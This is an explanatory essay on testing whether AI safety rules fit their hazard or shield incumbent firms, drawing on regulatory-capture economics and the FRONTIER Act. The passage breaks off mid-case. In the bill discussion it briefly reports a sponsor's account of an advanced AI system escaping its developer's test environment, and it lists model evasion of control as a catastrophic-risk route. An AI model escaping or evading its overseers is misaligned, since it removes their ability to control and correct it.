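# Testing whether a proposed AI safety rule fits the hazard or protects incumbent firms

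## How a safety rule can address a hazard and also protect incumbents

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for safety mostly place duties on the companies that build AI models. Lawmakers have proposed requiring an annual outside audit, in which a company with very capable models would pay an independent firm to inspect its records and check that it tests for dangers as it has promised.

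As a safety measure, the audit addresses the risk that a model might give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The company that sells the model knows far more about that risk than outsiders do, but it also has a financial interest in concluding that the model is safe. An auditor who can read the test records may catch a skipped test before anyone gets hurt.

A start-up may see the same audit as a barrier to entry. If the audit costs $2 million a year regardless of company size, a firm with $2 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a firm with $20 million spends 10%. The larger firm probably already employs people who keep the required records, and it may have helped decide what auditors look for.

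The same safety rule can address a hazard and protect incumbents. An audit that finds skipped tests can still be expensive for start-ups, and that expense doesn't make it worse at finding them. People arguing over AI safety rules often mistakenly treat either point as a rebuttal of the other.

A rule's *hazard* is the harm it is officially meant to prevent. Its *mechanism* is whom it covers, what they must do, who checks, and what happens after a failure. *Fit* is how far the mechanism reduces the hazard, and it is worse when the mechanism misses things it should cover or covers things it doesn't need to. An *incumbent* is a firm already in the market when a government proposes the rule. An *entrant* is a firm that is new to the market or might join it.

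*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written as a power of ten such as 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros). Lawmakers use it as a rough stand-in for capability. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies. A *frontier developer* is a firm that develops the most capable models, though each AI law defines the term differently. A *licence* is official permission that a firm needs to train, release or evaluate a model. An *evaluation mandate* is a legal duty to submit models or safety practices to tests or audits, such as the annual audit.

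### Why a firm might want a rule

The suspicion that regulation serves the firms it restrains is much older than AI. Its best-known statement is in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), where the economist George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He listed what an industry might want from the state's power to coerce, which no company has: subsidies, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), help in fixing prices, or control over the entry of new rivals.

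Control over market entry matters most for AI. Stigler used it to explain why the United States set quotas on imported oil in the name of national defence, at a cost to the country of $5 billion or more a year. Refiners could have sought cash from the treasury instead, but they would have had to share it with every newcomer to refining. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

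Stigler's thesis is too strong as a general law. An anniversary essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago centre named after him, lists overclaiming first among his article's five core weaknesses. Stigler did allow for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, which plainly hurt the producers. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that the phrase "regulatory capture", now commonly associated with the article, never appears in it.

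By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. The public had reason to want limits because heavy trucks damage roads, and railroads also had reason to because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation," George Stigler compared each state's weight limit with the number of trucks on its farms, the average length of its railroad hauls, and the share of its highways with a good surface.

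For four-wheel trucks, all three factors mattered. States with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if the limits reflected concern about road damage, although Stigler conceded that heavy truck use might also lead to better roads. States with long rail hauls, where railroads had less to fear from trucks, also allowed heavier ones. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits across 48 states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only about a quarter, and the effect of road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. So a limit that addressed a real hazard could also reflect a competitor's interests, and the balance between the two differed by class of truck.

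Rules like these have backers with quite different motives. The economist Bruce Yandle named this arrangement in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). When he reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he expected to teach the regulators some economics, but he met some industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. The name comes from the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for those laws, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them too because their legal competitors had to close that day.

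Yandle argued that regulators also have their own reasons to favor simple, uniform rules, which are easy to enforce and leave officials few decisions to get wrong. He mentions petrochemical plants that had to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, when a target for the whole plant would have controlled pollution equally well at much lower cost. A clumsy rule is therefore weak evidence that an industry influenced it, since regulators may have chosen it because it was the easiest to enforce.

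The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance over public regulation, applies the image to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and incumbent AI companies as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere, and that a company may join them because it shares their concerns. It argues that AI safety laws invite such coalitions whatever the size of the risks, so private arrangements such as insurance and voluntary standards may be preferable. The claim about coalitions seems right. But the bootlegger's profit has no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm. A reader who thinks the risks of AI are large will want the comparison between laws and private arrangements to account for their size before accepting the institute's conclusion.

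Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. The rivals cut their output and raise their prices, and the favoured firm sells at the higher price. If a rule adds $1 to that firm's average cost per unit and the market price rises by $3, the firm earns $2 more on every unit it still sells. In predatory pricing, the older theory, a firm sells at a loss until its rival gives up, hoping to recover the money afterwards. Hviid and Olczak, summarising the argument in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, write that raising rivals' costs is a more credible strategy because it can be profitable in the short run and the rival need not leave the market.

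Salop and Scheffman modelled variable costs, which grow with each unit sold. The annual audit is closer to a fixed cost, because it costs about the same for a company with ten customers as for one with ten million. A fixed cost has little effect on the price an existing rival charges in the short run, but it affects whether that rival stays in the market and whether new rivals enter.

### Two forms of capture

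Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards an industry's interest and away from the public's. In arguments about AI, the phrase usually means that incumbents support strict rules to keep competitors out. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), think this usage is too narrow. They define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad rules that no company influenced and good rules that companies successfully lobbied for.

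That definition covers influence in either direction. *Capture by entry barrier* makes a rule harder on entrants than the hazard requires. *Capture by weakening* makes a rule lighter on the regulated firms than the hazard requires, or prevents the rule altogether. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) calls weakening "corrosive capture".

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, is a standard example of weakening. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026), a blog post, recounts what a federal investigation found after the Deepwater Horizon platform exploded in April 2010 and killed eleven workers. Agency staff had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies they regulated, and inspection reports had been approved without proper review. The case shows how a safety rule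 can remain in force on paper while its enforcement weakens, though it doesn't prove that an honest inspector would have prevented the explosion.

The two forms of capture call for opposite remedies. Legislators should lighten a rule that acts as an entry barrier, at least for entrants, and tighten a rule that firms have weakened. An accusation of "capture" is therefore of little use to anyone drafting a law unless the accuser specifies which form they mean.

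One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about a rule that would shift requirements from the developers of general-purpose models (models that serve many different tasks) to deployers, the companies that build those models into products. Such a rule would be too light on developers and perhaps too heavy on deployers. Start-ups can also seek weaker rules. Two interviewees brought up Mistral, a French AI start-up, and Cédric O, a former senior French official with a stake in the company who lobbied for a provision that would exempt it from requirements in the European Union's AI Act.

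### Fit and advantage are two questions

A safety rule can reduce its hazard, favour incumbents, do both, or do neither, and there are examples of all four in older industries. Its effect on the hazard depends on models, dangers and checks, while its effect on incumbents depends on costs and competitors.

| | Incumbents gain an edge over entrants | Incumbents gain no edge over entrants |
|---|---|---|
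| **Good fit** | Drug approval: makers must prove that a new drug is safe and effective, at a cost that large firms bear more easily | A heavy tax on whiskey, if the hazard is drinking: each bottle costs more, whoever distils it |
| **Poor fit** | Truck limits in Texas and Louisiana in the early 1930s: lower payloads for trucks that competed with more railroad stations | Catalytic converters as Yandle described them in 1983: drivers ruined them with cheaper leaded petrol |

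The drug example comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, a sympathetic reader of Stigler. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still harm competition. Large drug companies can absorb the cost of proving a drug safe far more easily than small innovators can. Peltzman makes a similar point about the 2010 Dodd-Frank reforms, which were meant to make American banks safer and led many smaller banks to exit.

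The truck limits are the clearest case of the opposite kind of rule. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served a single railroad station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more to 7,000 pounds. The number of stations on a truck's route mattered a great deal to the railroads, but it has no effect on how much the truck's weight wears out the road.

In the right-hand column, the whiskey tax is Stigler's example of a regulation that hurts its industry. The claim that it fits a hazard rests on the usual assumption that people drink less when alcohol costs more. The converter rule was also aimed at a real hazard, but unleaded petrol cost more than leaded, so thrifty drivers filled up with leaded and wrecked their converters. Yandle judged that this caused more air pollution than slightly modified engines would have. Nothing in his account suggests that the rule gave established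 carmakers an advantage. The problem went away as leaded petrol left the market, so a rule's fit can change even when its text stays the same.

An advantage for incumbents does not by itself show capture. If no cheaper way of screening drugs would protect patients as well, then safety requires the burden on small drug companies. The same would hold for the burden an AI audit puts on small developers. Stigler made this kind of comparison when he argued that a tariff would have been more economical than the oil quotas if the aim had really been national defence.

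Whether a rule fits the hazard and whether it protects incumbents are separate questions, but the same feature of a rule can affect both. A compute threshold low enough to cover start-ups whose models pose no special danger fits the hazard badly and burdens entrants. Exempting every small company spares entrants but misses the hazard if one of them builds a dangerous model.

The table can also miss capture, because it records only established firms' advantages over new ones, and weakening a rule often benefits every regulated firm equally. The lax inspections at the Minerals Management Service would fall in the same cell as Yandle's catalytic converter rule, as a poor fit with no clear advantage for established firms, even though the agency was captured and the converter rule may have been an honest mistake.

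### Evidence from AI policy

In the abstract of *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), reproduced on the reference site Longterm Wiki, Thomas Metcalf warns that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture and that only a few authors have tried to raise the alarm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for three features that make AI and other high-technology industries especially prone to capture: rapid innovation, information asymmetry between companies and regulators, and the concentration of resources in few hands.

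Officials who cannot keep up with a technology must ask the companies how it behaves, and the companies can answer selectively. R Street adds that companies can use the same advantage to influence legal definitions so that compliance costs fall on others. Large incumbents are also already organised politically, while the founders of future companies have no lobbyists. These advantages create an opportunity for capture but do not settle which form to expect, because a regulator who depends on companies for information can be talked into a needless requirement or out of a necessary one.

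In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews, mostly in the United States, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that this concern applied to AI. One said that AI developers had not yet commercialised their products successfully and so were not seeking regulatory protection for them. The other thought that talk of regulatory barriers to entry made no sense in an industry where a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

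Those answers count against the popular assumption that capture in AI means incumbents demanding strict rules. They are also early, with the remark about commercial success dating from the start of 2024. R Street, writing after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, argues that firms have since gained more reason to seek protection from competition. By its account, quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and leadership has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Even in 2024, one former congressional staffer described a way to raise rivals' costs, telling Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors up to the same level.

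The interviews were loosely structured, so if only three people raised a subject, we can't conclude that the other fourteen rejected it. Interviewees saw a prepared table of channels of influence before they picked out the important ones, so the high counts for agenda-setting (15 interviews) and direct advocacy (13) partly reflect the prompt. The sample was not random, and the researchers approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked what the goals of AI regulation should be and got 14 different answers, which matters because judging an outcome to be contrary to the public interest requires some view of what that interest is. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was already captured, and Wei and colleagues caution against saying that it is.

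In a larger and more strongly worded study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, including lobbying, the "revolving door" between government and industry jobs, and research funding. They then read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justifications in the articles were that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape. Both are arguments for lighter rules, so the study, like the interviews, suggests that capture tends to weaken regulation.

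The study's totals may depend as much on how the articles were chosen as on what companies do. Twenty-five articles came from a private forum where researchers had been sharing news about the subject. The other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first set and 3 per cent of the second, and the revolving door appeared in 24 per cent and 5 per cent.

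The coding was difficult too. Two people read each article independently, and before comparing notes they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and none in common in 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is a recognised method but makes the final count depend on judgement. The list of mechanisms is also broad. It includes disregard for existing copyright and privacy law, product hype, and complaints of unfair treatment, any of which can occur without a change to a safety rule. Under Wei and colleagues' two-part definition, the study provides evidence of influence and attempted influence but does not establish the outcome. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish causal effects on regulation.

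Suppose Reuters reports that AI executives met with a minister, and a month later the minister raises a compute threshold. The report establishes that the meeting took place. A former official might add in an interview that the executives wanted the change, but that would still fall short of the standard of proof Carpenter has proposed for a finding of capture. Neither source can establish whether the minister would have raised the threshold anyway, whether the old threshold would have caught any dangerous model that the new one misses, or which companies saved money because of the change.

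## Stating the hazard and tracing how the rule would reduce it

An analyst can judge whether a threshold would cover dangerous models without knowing who lobbied the minister. The analyst needs the text of the rule, a precise statement of the harm, and evidence on how the rule would affect that harm. This work has to come before any inquiry into influence, because nobody can tell whether a rule is too strict or too lenient without knowing what is needed to reduce the hazard.

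### Writing down the hazard

A usable statement of a hazard includes an actor, an act, a harm and a size. "Biological risk from AI" includes none of these. A better version is that a person with no laboratory training (the actor) uses a model's help, which they couldn't have found elsewhere, to grow and release a pathogen (the act), killing or seriously injuring (the harm) more than 50 people in one attack (the size).

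Changing one part of the hazard statement can change which rule would help. A model that refuses dangerous questions may stop a novice who has no other source of help. It would do little to stop a state weapons laboratory, whose staff already know the biology and might prefer to steal the model and remove its refusals. A rule on securing model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) matters more against such a laboratory. A rule about screening customers would not help if the model itself carried out an attack that nobody asked for. The size of the hazard affects how much burden a rule could impose and still be worth having.

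### From trigger to harm avoided

A rule reduces a hazard only if several things happen in order. First, a trigger, such as a level of training compute, must bring a firm under the rule. The firm must then carry out a duty that reveals or changes something. For example, an audit might reveal a skipped test, or a security requirement might make a model harder to steal. A manager, an official, a court or a customer then has to act on what the duty reveals, and that action has to prevent the harm.

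For each link in the chain, the analyst asks what must be true for it to hold and what evidence bears on that. The annual audit, for example, can reveal a skipped test only if auditors can recognise one. A regulator could check this by giving two auditors the same records and comparing their findings. An audit finding matters only if whoever receives it has both the power and a reason to respond. At the Minerals Management Service, lax inspections broke the chain near that point.

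Each link between the rule and the hazard needs different evidence. Capability tests on models above and below a threshold help show whether the trigger covers the dangerous models, enforcement records help show whether firms comply, and attempts to misuse a model before and after a firm changes its safeguards help show whether the changes reduce the hazard. Some of this evidence won't exist for a new rule. An assessment should mark any link that lacks evidence as an assumption and note what observation would settle it.

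### Why every trigger is a proxy

In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, to show that general words have a settled core of meaning and a doubtful edge. Lon Fuller raised a different difficulty in his reply the same year. If residents mounted a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, it would certainly be a vehicle, but it would endanger nobody.

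If the rule is meant to keep people in the park safe, forbidding the memorial is *over-inclusion*, which means the rule covers something that doesn't pose the hazard. *Under-inclusion* means the rule misses something that does, such as a galloping horse, which isn't a vehicle but could injure a child as badly as a bicycle could.

Both mistakes arise because "vehicle" is a proxy, an easily observed feature that usually accompanies the danger. A park keeper can see whether something has wheels and an engine, but not whether it is about to hurt someone. Legislators writing AI rules have the same problem. They want to cover models that could help to kill people, but they can't tell which models those are when a developer starts training, so the features they can observe are training compute, revenue and spending.

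A legislator could try to do without the proxy by banning "anything dangerous" from the park. A bill text from the U.S. Senate (2026) comes close to this by defining a frontier model as one that shows, or that someone could modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. This definition is closer to the hazard than a count of operations. But someone has to test a model, and decide what counts as a high level, before the developer can know whether the law applies. In practice the testers would use a benchmark score or an expert panel's verdict, and those are proxies too. So the fact that a trigger is a proxy is no reason to reject it. A better test is how many dangerous models it misses and how many harmless ones it catches, compared with another trigger that officials could apply.

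### Multiplying the links

A rough formula combines the links:

**Hazard reduced = share of the hazard covered × compliance × effectiveness of the duty**

The share covered is the fraction of the expected harm that would come through firms and models subject to the rule. Compliance is how fully those firms do what the rule requires. Effectiveness is the fraction of the harm that the duty prevents when a firm obeys it, including any harm prevented by officials using the information it produces.

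Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule covers 80% of the hazard, compliance is 90%, and the duty prevents half of the harm when followed. The rule then reduces the hazard by 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. If the duty prevents only 10% of the harm, the reduction falls to 7.2%. Covering the whole hazard and securing perfect compliance would raise it only to 10%, because the total can't exceed the smallest factor. Doubling the duty's effectiveness to 20%, with coverage and compliance unchanged, would raise it to 14.4%.

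Nobody knows these numbers to within a few points, so ranges are more honest. If, again with invented figures, coverage is between 60% and 90%, compliance between 70% and 95%, and effectiveness between 5% and 50%, the reduction could be anything from about 2% to about 43%. Most of that spread comes from effectiveness, so an analyst with time for one more piece of research should study effectiveness, even if the public argument is all about who falls under the threshold.

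Compliance has to be weighted by hazard, because firms differ in how dangerous their models are. If nine of ten covered firms comply but the tenth accounts for half of the covered hazard, hazard-weighted compliance is 50%. The estimate also has to account for attackers who switch models. If a quarter of the attackers the rule would have stopped succeed with an uncovered model instead, the 36% in the first example drops to 27%.

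The formula measures what a rule achieves and what it misses, but not over-inclusion, so a rule that covered every software company in the country could score very well. Judging fit therefore also requires counting the covered firms and models that don't pose the hazard.

### The FRONTIER Act's hazard and tiers

The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act, or FRONTIER Act, shows how the procedure works on a real bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House of Representatives as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It went to two committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

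In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on 19 November, the Democratic lead sponsor of H.R. 9925, Lori Trahan, released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Republican lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not formally joined the new version by 4 December, though the two were still talking. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

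The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has an unusually specific hazard. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also happen by one of these routes:

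- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

All four parts of a hazard statement are there. The actor is a person in the weapons route and the model in the other two. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the size as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, which, unlike the bill, would include an attack with exactly 50 victims. The difference hardly matters here, but it is a reason to work from the bill rather than a summary.

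The Act sorts developers into tiers, and a firm in a higher tier also has the duties of the tiers below it. The Act counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
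| Large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit of compliance with it; send regular summaries of the risks from internal use of models; register and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has gross revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO), an outside body that judges whether the firm's safeguards are adequate |

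The duty to report incidents covers more than catastrophic risks as the bill defines them. A "critical safety incident" includes theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Rep. Obernolte's office announced the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). In that announcement, Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, described an advanced system that had escaped its developer's test environment that week and gotten into other systems. That would probably count as loss of control, and the developer would have three days to report it.

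### What the definition leaves out

The "single incident" condition excludes harm that builds up over separate incidents. A model that committed a thousand unsupervised frauds of $2 million each would cause $2 billion in losses, but unless a court treated them all as one incident, none would come near the threshold. An accident that killed 40 people would also be too small to count. Property in the bill doesn't include the value of shares, so a stock-market crash that an AI system set off would not count because of lost share value alone.

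The gap between the first two routes is more surprising. Suppose a terrorist uses a model to plan an attack with ordinary explosives, and 60 people die. Explosives are not on the list of weapons, and the "no meaningful human oversight" route doesn't apply because a human directed the attack. The attack would fall outside the definition even if the model's help was decisive.

It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere. The second exclusion sensibly applies only when the other source is not a foundation model (the bill's term for a general-purpose model), so a developer couldn't excuse dangerous help by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too.

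Some of these exclusions look deliberate and defensible. A law about rare disasters needn't also handle fraud, which other laws already forbid. The treatment of explosives is harder to explain, unless the drafters thought that models add little to what a bomber can already learn, which is a testable claim.

### The links that rest on assumptions

The novice with a pathogen falls squarely within the definition, so it is a fair hazard on which to test the Act's chain.

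The trigger is based on the assumption that only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations can give a novice this kind of help. The bill applies only to foundation models, which must have broad training data and general output, so it doesn't cover a model trained only on biological data, however much compute was used to train it. Researchers could test the assumption by giving novices the same laboratory task with different models, some that meet the trigger and some that don't.

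The money tests also have a gap. A firm must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A research company that had spent $20 billion on training, but had no product to sell and no parent company with revenue, would therefore stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit. If it kept its model in-house, it would not have to publish a report either, because the public report is required only when a firm releases a model to others. Whether this matters depends on how likely such a company is and how dangerous an unreleased model can be. The Act evidently treats internal use as potentially dangerous, because it requires larger firms to report on it.

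The rule may also cover too much. The compute count includes the original training run as well as later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). On one reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned someone else's very large open model would count as having trained a frontier model, and would have to publish reports about it.

A large developer's framework must set out how the firm identifies its risk thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release. The firm sets its own thresholds, subject to minimum requirements that a new official would write later. The yearly audit checks whether the firm followed its framework. A firm with a lax framework could follow it, pass the audit and sell a model that helps the novice. An IVO judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but only in the top tier. Hashim and colleagues also find the revised version lenient.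 They call it the least prescriptive of three serious frontier AI bills and say it has no binding federal safety standards.

**Compliance.** Most violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day they continue. A firm at the bottom of the large tier, with $50 million in revenue over three years, takes in about $46,000 a day, so the maximum penalty is more than 20 times its daily revenue. For a firm with $50 billion in revenue a year, or about $137 million a day, the same penalty is less than 1% of daily revenue. A court could also order a firm to comply, which may concern a very large firm more than the fine.

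Penalties deter only if somebody finds the violation. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, which would include an employee, report a critical safety incident in confidence, but a skipped test isn't in itself such an incident. The new official must review incident reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

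**Who acts.** That official is the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill would create. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules on frameworks and IVOs and set up the reporting channels. A post on the forum LessWrong, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July text creates the position in a single line of its definitions, without an appropriation or hiring authority. An earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years, and special pay for technical experts, to support an existing centre in the Commerce Department. The fees in the July bill cover only the cost of the register. The post predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office".

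Congress could fund the office separately, so this weakness may be temporary. If it lasted, the office would have nobody qualified to read audit findings, and the public would have to rely on copies from which firms may remove trade secrets and details of their safeguards. The Secretary of Commerce could still halt a model by emergency order, but would do so on poor advice.

**The harm avoided.** Suppose the audit finds a skipped test, an official demands that the firm run it, and the test shows that the model would help the novice. The firm then has to add safeguards that work against someone determined to get round them. The Act's duties can expose weak safeguards, but they can't give the firm a way to build strong ones. Evidence on this link would come from comparing attempts to misuse models before and after firms respond to an audit. Some of it could come from California, New York and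 Illinois, which Rep. Trahan's office lists as having similar laws.

The duty and the office that acts on it seem to be the weakest of these links in the July text, and changing the compute threshold would not fix either.

### Two errors in stating the hazard

The FRONTIER Act does nothing about job losses or chatbots that harm teenagers, but these omissions don't show poor fit, because the bill's stated hazard is catastrophic risk. They are arguments for other laws, and the July version would leave states free to protect minors. If a critic suspects that lobbyists had a hazard removed from the bill, that is a serious complaint, but it concerns who wrote the definition and needs evidence from the drafting history.

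Supporters make the same error when they credit a rule with benefits unrelated to the hazard. Rep. Obernolte's office promises that the Act will keep the United States the global leader in AI and spare developers a patchwork of state rules. A single national standard might well be cheaper to follow, but that saving doesn't make a biological attack less likely, so it belongs in the assessment of the rule's costs.

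The other error is to accept a hazard so vague that any rule would fit it. In the same announcement Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor, warned that frontier models could "create serious chaos and harm". Supporters of a licence, an audit, a tax or a ban on open models could all claim that it would reduce chaos. "National economic security", in the Senate text, is nearly as vague, since it could cover a foreign model that undercuts American firms on price. An incumbent could then defend protection from competition as a safety measure, and nobody could show that the rule had failed.

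A simple check is whether the statement excludes any serious AI harm. The FRONTIER Act's definition passes because it excludes the 60 deaths from ordinary explosives. Anyone who thinks that exclusion is wrong can propose an amendment saying what the definition should cover, which nobody could do if the hazard were stated as "chaos".

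## Comparing the rule with other designs

A weakness in a rule, or a burden it places on new firms, counts against the rule only if lawmakers could have chosen something better. To find out, an analyst compares the rule with a *counterfactual design*, another rule that lawmakers could have chosen to address the same hazard.

### Running the comparison

The analyst first chooses one hazard against which to compare the designs. An audit meant to stop a novice from causing harm with a pathogen can't be ranked against a tax meant to address job losses, because the two address different hazards. A critic who changes the hazard partway through the comparison can make any rule look useless.

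The next step is to list the designs that were available, which should include no new rule, liability (letting victims sue after the harm) and existing law. In 2026 existing law already does a good deal. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, took effect in January. In June the Trump administration put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by blocking access for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had given no public explanation. So the federal government already had a crude way to stop a model without a new law from Congress.

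Other people's proposals also belong on the list. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in bills from California to Massachusetts, on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on 2 June, and Khan (2026) goes through it provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. One section of a draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball uses a different trigger, applying to systems that average at least 25 million American users a month. That threshold would exempt nearly every entrant but miss a dangerous model that a company kept in-house.

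The analyst then changes one feature at a time, because two whole bills may differ in twenty ways and comparing them won't show which difference matters. For the annual audit, for example, the analyst could change how companies pay and keep the auditor, records and schedule the same. The analyst rates each version on how much it reduces the hazard and how much it burdens entrants. The figures below are invented.

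| Design | Hazard reduced | Yearly cost to a start-up with $20 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0% | $0 |
| Published safety framework | 6% | $0.3 million |
| Annual audit, flat fee | 15% | $2 million |
| Annual audit, fee in proportion to revenue | 15% | $0.4 million |
| Annual audit, flat fee, plus a power to halt models | 22% | $2.5 million |

The flat-fee audit is a *dominated design*, because an available alternative reduces the hazard at least as much and burdens entrants less. Nothing dominates the version with the halting power. It costs the most and also achieves the most, so a choice between it and the cheaper audit depends on how much the extra protection is worth. (The cheaper audit isn't free to society, since larger companies would have to make up the difference in the auditors' fees.)

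An analyst can often make these ratings without knowing how effective the duty is, which is the most uncertain factor. The rough formula for hazard reduction multiplies coverage, compliance and effectiveness, so if two designs differ only in coverage, only coverage affects how they compare. If one covers 80% of the hazard and the other 76%, the second reduces the hazard 95% as much as the first, whether the duty prevents 5% of the harm or 50%. The analyst does need to estimate effectiveness when the feature under study changes it, as letting companies choose their own auditors might.

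If a provision is dominated, the hazard doesn't explain its extra burden. Incumbents may have asked for the provision. But regulators may also have wanted something easy to enforce, like the uniform smokestack cuts that Yandle described, or a drafter may have made a mistake, or a sponsor may have traded the provision for a vote. The comparison can't show which of these happened. It also can't rule out incumbent influence on a provision that isn't dominated, because incumbents may well lobby for a rule that is also the best one available.

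### Official versions of the test

Governments have used parts of this procedure for decades. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes a Competition Assessment Toolkit with a checklist for officials. They use it to check whether a proposal would limit the number or range of suppliers, their ability to compete, their incentive to compete, or the choices and information available to customers. Each heading includes more specific warning signs, such as a licence requirement, a large increase in the cost of entry, or rules that treat incumbents more leniently than newcomers.

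If any answer is "yes", officials move on to a fuller assessment, in which they look for a less restrictive way to reach the same goal. Most AI safety rules with any force would get at least one "yes". The checklist has no question about how well a rule reduces its hazard, so it can flag a burden but can't by itself identify a dominated design.

Circular A-4, a 2003 White House guide to assessing the costs and benefits of regulations, says US agencies should generally analyse at least three options for a major rule: the preferred one, a stricter one and a more lenient one. It also suggests considering different requirements for firms of different sizes, and publishing information instead of imposing a mandate. The guidance applies to rules that agencies write, but members of Congress can introduce a bill without analysing any alternatives, so outsiders who want the comparison usually have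 to do it themselves.

European courts apply a legally binding version of this comparison, the proportionality test. A judge asks whether a measure is suitable (it advances its aim at all), whether it is necessary (no milder measure would work as well), and whether its benefit is proportionate to its burden. The necessity question is similar to checking whether the measure is a dominated design.

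Germany's Federal Constitutional Court relied on this reasoning in 1958, after Bavarian officials refused to let a pharmacist open a shop in a town that already had one. The state feared that too many pharmacies would leave some struggling, and that their owners might then sell drugs carelessly. The court struck down the limit because Bavaria could first regulate how pharmacists sold drugs before restricting how many could open shops. The question of balance matters for cases like the halting power in the table, where more safety costs more.

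### The casket sellers

American courts have argued about dominated rules in a series of cases on caskets. In 1972 Tennessee's legislature reserved casket sales for licensed funeral directors. A licence required two years of training and an exam. Nathaniel Craigmiles, a pastor who sold caskets from a shop in Chattanooga, and several others challenged the law.

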